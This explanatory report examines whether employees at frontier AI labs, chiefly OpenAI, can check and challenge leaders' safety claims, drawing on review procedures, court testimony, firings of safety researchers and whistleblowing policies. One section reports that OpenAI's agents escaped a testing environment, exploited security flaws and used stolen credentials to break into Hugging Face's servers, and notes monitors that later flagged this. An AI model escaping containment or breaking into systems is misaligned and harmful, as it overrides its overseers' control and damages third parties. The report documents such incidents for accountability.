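# Whether AI lab staff can verify and challenge what their leaders say about safety

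## What leaders tell staff about safety, and how staff could check it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a release, some staff test whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. A few senior people receive the results and decide whether to release the model. Most employees usually see neither the results nor the discussion. They hear the outcome from a manager or at a company meeting, often in a single sentence saying that the model passed its tests, that the safety board approved it, that the lawyers say it needs no review, or that the risk is acceptable.

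The leader who says this may be right, mistaken, lying, or repeating something heard third-hand, and all of these sound the same to an employee. Whether the employee can tell them apart depends on the kind of statement and on whom they can ask.

### How a company decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a new way for such harm to occur, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing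 it.

Staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing. If it has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections are good enough. Then the group makes a recommendation.

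The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

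According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, legal and compliance reviews alongside this process check that risk management follows the rules, and the legal department oversees changes to that document. But the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model.

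The procedure is harder for staff to follow because "release" can mean letting staff use a model as well as selling it, and because the rules change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so an employee who looks up the 2025 text may be reading an old rule.

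### Four kinds of statement

| Kind | What a leader might say | What could confirm it | Who usually has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The model passed the test." | The test logs and report; the people who ran the test | The testing team, the review body, senior executives |
| Procedure | "The review body approved it." | The body's written decision; any of its members | Members, senior executives, the board's committee |
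| Law | "Our lawyers say it needs no review." | The written advice; the lawyer who gave it | Company lawyers and the executives they advised |
| Judgement | "The risk is acceptable." | Nothing settles it; a written justification gives the reasons | The decision-maker and the review body |

Factual claims are often the easiest to check, but "passed" can mean opposite things. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the company hopes the model does badly, so a manager who says it passed probably means that it scored low. In its governance framework, OpenAI uses the word for a model that scores high enough to suggest it has the dangerous capability. Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI considers test reports most useful when their writers state which claim they designed the test to support. An employee who hears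 only "it passed" doesn't know which meaning the manager intended, which harness was used, or what claim the test was designed to support.

A true report of a passed test can also reassure people too much. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access.

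Statements about procedure are hard to check mostly because their wording is ambiguous. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and an executive approves, so "the group approved it" is imprecise at best. Even whether a team exists can depend on wording. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that nobody disputed that senior staff within existing teams now held responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. An employee told that "Preparedness cleared it" would have to ask which people that meant.

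When leaders tell staff what the company's lawyers said, they are claiming both that the lawyers said it and that the lawyers were right. One conversation could settle what was said, if the lawyer were free to talk. Whether the lawyers were right depends on which rule they had in mind. "No statute requires us to file anything" is very different from "our own framework requires no review", but the first could easily turn into the second after two or three retellings.

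### Why judgements resist checking

When leaders say "the risk is acceptable", they combine an estimate of what might happen with a decision about how much danger to tolerate. Staff can't check the decision against log files, and the estimate is uncertain even for people with excellent access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

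Risk estimates also change. OpenAI first thought that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. After more tests, it believed that Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. And a release that causes no disaster doesn't prove that the people who called its risk acceptable were right. If each release carried a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, nineteen in twenty would end well on average, and those people would seem to have been right each time.

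An employee can still check, for example, whether anyone wrote down the reasons for a judgement and what evidence they relied on. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it finds a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might no longer hold. Those conditions are the most useful part for a sceptic, who can look for signs that one of them has occurred. A safety case would be a fuller version of this documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines it as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. The company describes safety cases as an aspiration.

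### Verifying, challenging and whistleblowing

Staff verify a leader's statement about safety when they use a source the leader does not control to establish whether it is true. They challenge it when they dispute the statement, or a decision based on it, in a way that obliges someone to answer. They can do either without the other. An engineer can read the test logs, find that the manager was right and tell nobody. Another can object in a meeting without any evidence, and may be justified in doing so.

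Sources can be partly under the speaker's control. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a fairly independent source on a product manager's claims but a less independent one on the chief executive's, because the chief executive appoints the group.

Asking a reviewer whether a meeting took place is not whistleblowing, which means taking a concern to a regulator, a journalist or the public and carries its own legal risks. Outsiders also have less access to the evidence than staff do. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that readers can hardly confirm what a company reports about its internal models and infrastructure without access to them. They add that disclosure at least creates a record against which people can check later claims. Inside the company, too, a leader's written statement is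 easier to check six months later than a spoken remark.

Speaking up, a broader term in the research literature, means voicing a concern, question or objection at work, usually to someone more senior. It becomes a challenge only if somebody has to respond. Two concepts help to explain why people keep quiet. Authority gradient, a term from aviation, is the difference in power between two people at work. The steeper the gradient, the less likely the junior person is to object. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for raising problems. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, asking for example whether colleagues hold mistakes against people. People may still speak freely under a steep gradient, perhaps because the senior person keeps asking for objections. Neither concept covers access to information. A team's members may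 all feel free to object even if none of them can open the test results.

### The mechanisms

Company counsel, whether in-house or outside lawyers, represent the company, so an employee who confides in them cannot count on them to keep the conversation from management. But they may be the only people who know what legal advice the company received.

Independent counsel, a lawyer who represents the employee, can explain what the law requires and which documents the employee may safely keep or share. That lawyer normally cannot find out what the company's own lawyers advised.

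An ombudsperson is a neutral person outside the management line who hears concerns in confidence and helps resolve them, usually without the power to make decisions. They can help by putting a question to the review body without revealing who asked.

An anonymous channel is a phone line or website where people can report without giving their names. It often allows two-way messages so that investigators can ask for more information. In a team of five, the details of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

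Access to test records means staff can read the results, and ideally the logs and set-up behind them, without going through the leader who summarised them. This access is most useful for checking statements of fact. A summary provided on request is a weaker check, because someone has chosen what to include.

An embedded assessor is a person from an outside organisation who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. Companies have long used outside testers, who mainly examine models. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded assessors who can also follow decisions, talk to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. They could therefore check what leaders tell staff about procedure.

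Labs have only recently begun to embed outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still redact evidence. In the study of research speed, it let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Staff who read the published version therefore have to trust METR instead of management, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the redacted evidence themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessor organisations and includes discussions with employees among its protocols. Anthropic noted in September 2026 that no standards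 yet existed for what such assessors should see or how they should report.

### An invented example

Ruth is an engineer at a hypothetical company whose rules match OpenAI's 2025 framework. On Monday her manager tells the team that an improved coding model ships on Thursday and that "legal says it doesn't need review". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has described a real dispute of this kind. To check her manager's claim about the review, Ruth would have to take roughly these steps.

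1. Ask the manager who said this, and about which review. The manager may have it second-hand and not know. Ruth may also decide not to ask, because the question sounds like an accusation and the manager writes her performance review.
2. Read the rule. It covers updates to existing models if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Whether this one does is a question about test results, which she has not seen.
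3. Request the results. Here she may hit a circle: the company compiles its formal report for models that the framework covers, so if someone has already declared this one exempt, there may be no report to summarise. If one exists, the company can withhold highly sensitive parts.
4. Ask a member of the review body whether it ruled the model exempt. In doubtful cases that ruling belongs to the body and not to the lawyers. The member may decline to discuss it, or may answer on Friday.
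5. Ask the lawyer what the advice was and which facts it rested on. The lawyer may refuse, since the advice belongs to the company.
6. If doubts remain, object to someone who has to reply. The reply may be a polite sentence with no reasons in it, the release may go ahead regardless, and Ruth may pay for it later in ways that are hard to prove.

Suppose step 5 goes well, and the lawyer says she advised only that no statute required a filing. Ruth has then verified that the manager's sentence was wrong, but she still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. She also hasn't shown that Thursday's release would break the rules, because the chief executive may decide without the review body. She has three days to put a good question to whoever decided.

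### What kinds of evidence exist

Most direct evidence from AI labs comes from testimony, internal messages that became public, company policies, and statements by people who resigned. A well-documented case can prove that something happened and show where a check failed, and a policy shows what a company promised. Neither shows how often leaders' statements are wrong or whether an ombudsperson would have made a difference.

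Controlled and statistical evidence therefore has to come from other fields. Medical researchers have run simulations in which a senior doctor, working from a script, makes a bad decision and a trainee either objects or goes along. Random assignment lets them isolate a cause, but the simulations last only an afternoon and nobody's career is at stake. Field studies in hospitals follow real teams, but their results are ambiguous because a ward that reports more errors may be making more of them or hiding fewer. Inquiries into accidents in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power can often obtain internal documents and question witnesses, so they reconstruct who knew what in great detail. But they take place after something has gone wrong and seldom study organisations that had the same habits but no accident. Data from corporate hotlines span many companies and years but exclude people who never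 called.

All of this applies imperfectly to AI labs, mainly because Ruth cannot see the facts she would need to check what her leaders say about safety. A nurse who sees a surgeon about to operate on the wrong knee already has the fact she needs, and her problem is how to challenge him.

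## Cases from inside AI companies

Most of the publicly known cases come from OpenAI, whose disputes have gone to court and whose former employees have talked a great deal. One of the best-documented cases closely resembles Ruth's problem, except that the person who doubted the statement was one of the company's most senior people.

### A model that "legal" had cleared

When Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, chief executive Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the internal deployment safety board, which at the time reviewed models before release. Murati asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She made sure the board reviewed the model anyway, according to a summary of her testimony by AI Directory.

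Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, testified in a video shown to the court in Oakland, California, in May 2026 during *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. When a lawyer asked whether Sam Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, Murati answered "no", Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026). She also called the difference between the two men's accounts a "misalignment", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. *The New Yorker* had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

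Altman testified six days later. He disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). This general denial does not establish what he told Murati or why.

Murati's testimony is good evidence of what she heard and did, but weaker evidence that Altman lied. He may have misunderstood something Kwon said, and the word "misalignment" would also fit a misunderstanding. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to damage him. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, told much the same story in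 her book *The Optimist* a year before the trial.

A junior employee could hardly have done the same. Murati heard the claim from Altman himself and worked alongside Kwon, the lawyer he had cited. Kwon could answer her because she was an officer of the company he advised, but he might not have replied to an engineer four levels down. When his account differed from Altman's, she had the authority to insist on a review without having to prove who was right. An engineer who got the same answer would still have needed an executive to act on it.

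She began by going to the person whose authority Altman had cited, and a junior employee could at least do the same. If Altman had told her only that the model didn't need a review, she would first have had to find out who had decided that.

### What OpenAI's directors were told in 2022

OpenAI's directors had a formal right to question Altman but still missed things. According to Hagey, Altman told them in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

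Around the same time, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved the model. Nobody told the directors, and Hagey writes that one of them learned of the test only when an employee stopped them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) recounts in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied the test, then acknowledged it after a former OpenAI employee went public.

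Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also described the Indian deployment in *Musk v. Altman*, according to NeuronFeed. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that exchange and lists the deployment among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman a year later. The comparison with xAI may be fair, but it doesn't explain why the approval was missing.

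Toner's request took little effort because she had a specific claim to check and the standing to demand the paper behind it. No such request would have uncovered the test in India, because no director knew to ask about it. The board depended on somebody junior being willing to talk to a director in a corridor to learn of that test.

### November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples, so staff had to take the directors' word for it.

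More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. They complained that the board had given them no written evidence for its allegations. Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, also pressed the board for a fuller justification. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

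Colleagues held some of the evidence. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, confirmed at the trial that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He then signed the letter calling for Altman's return, which he said was an attempt to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the dismissal, according to a summary of *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. So Murati, as interim chief executive, was asking the board to justify itself while staff did not know that she had contributed to its case.

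Altman returned within days, and OpenAI replaced three of the four directors who had voted against him. The company later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI said the investigation had found that the old board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The company did not publish the report.

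Toner's account at the trial was more mixed. She described a pattern of behaviour, with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. This doesn't necessarily contradict WilmerHale, because a director can lose trust in someone over what he said about safety approvals without thinking the product was dangerous. But an employee in 2024 who wanted to know whether safety had played any part had only the company's summary to rely on.

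Staff overwhelmingly opposed the directors' decision to remove Altman and got it reversed, but they could not verify the directors' claim about him. They may still have been right to want him back.

### Exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. If they refused, or broke the promise, they stood to lose the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

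Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* that May. Altman wrote on X that he hadn't known about the clause on equity and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he had read them, but it gave employees evidence to weigh against his statement. OpenAI said it would stop using and enforcing the terms, and released former staff from them. This is one of the clearest cases of an objection changing a company's policy, though the change came only after a journalist had obtained the documents.

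Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the same month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied in a public note that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Employees could not have told from these statements whether any particular safety test had suffered. Another former employee was more specific, saying the safety work on the model GPT-4o was rushed to meet a shipping date.

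In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to take away earned pay because of such criticism.
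2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let current and former staff voice concerns about risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Granting the four requests would make it easier for employees to challenge leaders, but none would let them see test results, so they could still be unable to find out whether a model had passed.

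Two months later Kokotajlo said that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what those researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's (2024) request for comment.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In 2026 two OpenAI employees complained to top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, which they could see for themselves. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. *The New York Times* saw the messages, and Marcus reproduced the opening of its report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

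Months later, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sabin wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the company had also failed to act on more immediate signs, some of them weeks old, that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

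OpenAI has since said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). But it did not mention the two employees' warnings when it wrote to Representative Greg Casar on 31 August. Casar and nineteen other House Democrats complained about the omission in October, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

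This is stronger evidence than most testimony because the exchange was in writing. The employees went to people with the power to act and got an answer. The answer was of little use, though, because the executives cited the schedule and did not dispute the point about monitoring.

Better monitoring might have helped. When OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the break-in, they flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. This supports the employees, but OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what had gone wrong. It is also not public how many other warnings the same executives received that year, or how many of those turned out to be groundless.

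### Dismissals with disputed reasons

OpenAI has several times fired people who had raised concerns and given a different reason for firing them. Outsiders have not been able to determine who is right in any of these disputes.

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with directors after a serious incident, and that managers reprimanded him for going to the board. He says the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

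In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive in charge of product policy who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Tech Brew (2026) credited the story to *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. These statements don't show whether the discrimination complaint was real or a pretext, and the evidence that could is in a personnel file.

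The dispute over three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, is better documented. OpenAI dismissed them around 1 October 2026. It first said publicly that an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) cites a more specific report in *The Wall Street Journal* that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

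Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was its technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He says the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

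OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from anything he shared. In a post quoted in the ABC News article, he wrote that he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

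They addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of a press leak about new models that would be harder to monitor. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board memo, which nobody at the company had ever raised with them. They asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, because they thought conduct the company had accepted in September had become grounds for dismissal in October.

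OpenAI responded with an internal memo from a research leader, who praised the three and told staff that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when *TechCrunch* asked which policies the three had broken. Bot Mutiny also found no report of an outside review of either side's account.

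More details emerged in late October. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Casar's group asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

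Both sides' accounts may be true. A researcher who discusses work in disappearing messages on a private phone could break a rule about handling information without revealing any secrets. It remains unclear whether OpenAI would have fired someone less outspoken for the same thing. OpenAI could help answer that by showing an independent reviewer how it treated comparable breaches.

The memo is itself a leader's statement that remaining OpenAI staff cannot check. They know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders on safety were fired, but not which rule those colleagues broke. The fired researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. The researchers are not neutral, but a cautious employee would probably react that way even if the firings were justified.

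One of their fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR among its first embedded assessors.

### Resignations and petitions in 2026

Staff can challenge leaders by resigning, but leaders don't have to respond, and those who leave lose access to the evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". According to *Digital Market Reports*, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

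Robinson's departure deserves more weight than most departures as evidence about OpenAI, because his job required him to know what the safety tests had found. But "broken" is a judgement about a culture, and a colleague could not use it to check whether any particular report was accurate.

Staff who stay can sign petitions together. According to the letter from the three dismissed researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about the speed of advanced AI development. Firing that many people at once would be hard, so signing a petition is safer for each of them than emailing an executive. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have since said similar things in public. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay about pacing the frontier. No public evidence shows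 whether the petition persuaded them or they already agreed.

A petition also does little to help someone who doubts one specific statement. In November, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety.

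An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. An employee can't tell from either reply whether the executives have read the same test results as the researchers. If they haven't, showing them the results could fix part of the problem, but if they have, the two groups disagree about how much danger to accept.

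### Google, Meta and xAI

Staff who objected openly had their clearest success at Google, though the dispute was about military use rather than model testing. In 2018 employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told them the contract was worth only $9 million. Thousands signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. *The Intercept* then published internal emails in which Google staff expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

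Two years after Maven, following an internal review, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and wrote that she would otherwise plan her departure. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, listed this demand among the conditions that Google would not meet. He told staff that the paper had not met the company's standards and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the way her departure had led some employees to doubt their place at Google, and the company later changed how it handles such exits and how it reviews research.

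At Google DeepMind, nearly 200 employees signed a letter in May 2024 over reports that Google was selling AI services to militaries. They asked leaders to investigate and to create a body to prevent military use in future. Google repeated that it complied with its own AI principles, which was the claim the employees wanted checked. In August, *Time* reported, citing four employees, that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

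In 2025 *Reuters* obtained internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta called the passages erroneous and removed them after the reporters asked about them. An employee who checked whether the right people had signed off would have found that they had, so that check would not have exposed the problem.

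Much less is known about xAI. In February 2026 an anonymous former employee told *The Verge* that safety was a "dead org" there. The remark may be accurate, but it includes no example of staff checking a safety claim or leaders answering an objection.

### Gaps in the public record

Successful checks tend to leave no public trace, because someone who asks a lawyer a question and gets a straight answer has little to tell a journalist. Murati's check had succeeded by late 2023, and the public might never have heard of it if OpenAI's directors had not dismissed Altman or Musk had not sued. There may be dozens of similar checks at every AI company or almost none.

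Litigation produces sworn statements and internal documents, but the parties choose what to bring out. Lawyers for Musk, who owns a competitor to OpenAI, used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Some witnesses also had ties to the parties. Shivon Zilis, a former director who works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling it. Documents can also complicate an account. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field judged that Murati's own records mostly confused her story.

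Employees who talk to reporters without permission have good reason to stay anonymous, but readers then can't tell whether two articles rely on the same people. Readers also can't tell whether a source saw the test results or only heard about them from others.

The large share of cases from OpenAI may also be misleading. OpenAI's leaders may make more doubtful statements than their rivals do. But OpenAI's staff may be more willing to talk, or more cases may be known because a billionaire sued OpenAI and obtained its executives' messages, which has not yet happened to Google DeepMind.

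## What company policies let staff see and report

An employee without Murati's rank depends on the company's written rules. OpenAI's are the easiest to examine because the company publishes them. The *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people's health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns, and most doubts about what a leader said about a model would probably count as safety concerns.

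### A safety concern at OpenAI, step by step

Suppose Ruth, the engineer in the earlier example, works at OpenAI and still doubts that the model shipping on Thursday is exempt from review. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework first among its examples of safety concerns, so her concern qualifies.

1. Ruth raises it in the ordinary course of work, for example in a launch meeting. OpenAI prefers this because resolving such concerns can take a lot of context.
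2. If that fails, or she is uncomfortable doing it, she goes to the Compliance team or uses the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance manages. OpenAI promises that it can't get at the metadata that would identify her. Compliance can send her questions through the line, and she can decline to answer.
3. Compliance discusses the concern with "relevant subject matter experts". OpenAI doesn't promise that they will come from outside the team whose decision she doubts, and in a specialised field the relevant expert may well have worked on the launch.
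4. Compliance and the experts may conclude that the appropriate people have made the decision or are making it. Otherwise they can pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
5. Compliance tells her when the review is over. OpenAI warns that not every concern will end to the employee's complete satisfaction.

OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It is meant to establish whether the right decision makers are deciding, or have decided, "based on sufficient information". That differs from Ruth's question, which is whether her manager's sentence was true.

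For claims about procedure, the two questions are nearly the same. If a lawyer exempted the model when the Safety Advisory Group should have ruled on it, Compliance ought to notice that the wrong person decided. Murati checked a claim of this kind in 2023.

A decision can pass a compliance review even if staff were given false information about it. For example, a manager might tell the team that the model passed a test it had failed, while the chief executive sees the real result and approves the release anyway. Because the right person decided with sufficient information, Compliance could close the review without anyone correcting what the team had heard.

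The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring in 2026 might not have got much further with this process. The executives had read the warning and put the schedule first, and Compliance could describe that as a business decision with appropriate people involved. Compliance's best chance of helping would have been to take the warning to the board's committee.

OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to pause and consider whether it had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If so, the company writes, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. This is decent advice for someone who was in the meeting, but Ruth wasn't, so she would need the records to answer any of these questions.

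### How OpenAI handles misconduct

Reports of misconduct get a much firmer process.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break the law or a company policy? | Did the right people decide on sufficient information? |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Method | Gathering documents and interviewing those involved | Review and discussion |
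| First reply | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No deadline |
| Progress report | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline; notice when the review ends |
| Board body that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible for some types, 30 to 45 days after closing | None promised |

The missing deadlines matter a lot when a model ships in three days. Even the 30-day limit would be too slow for Ruth, but she would at least know when she could complain.

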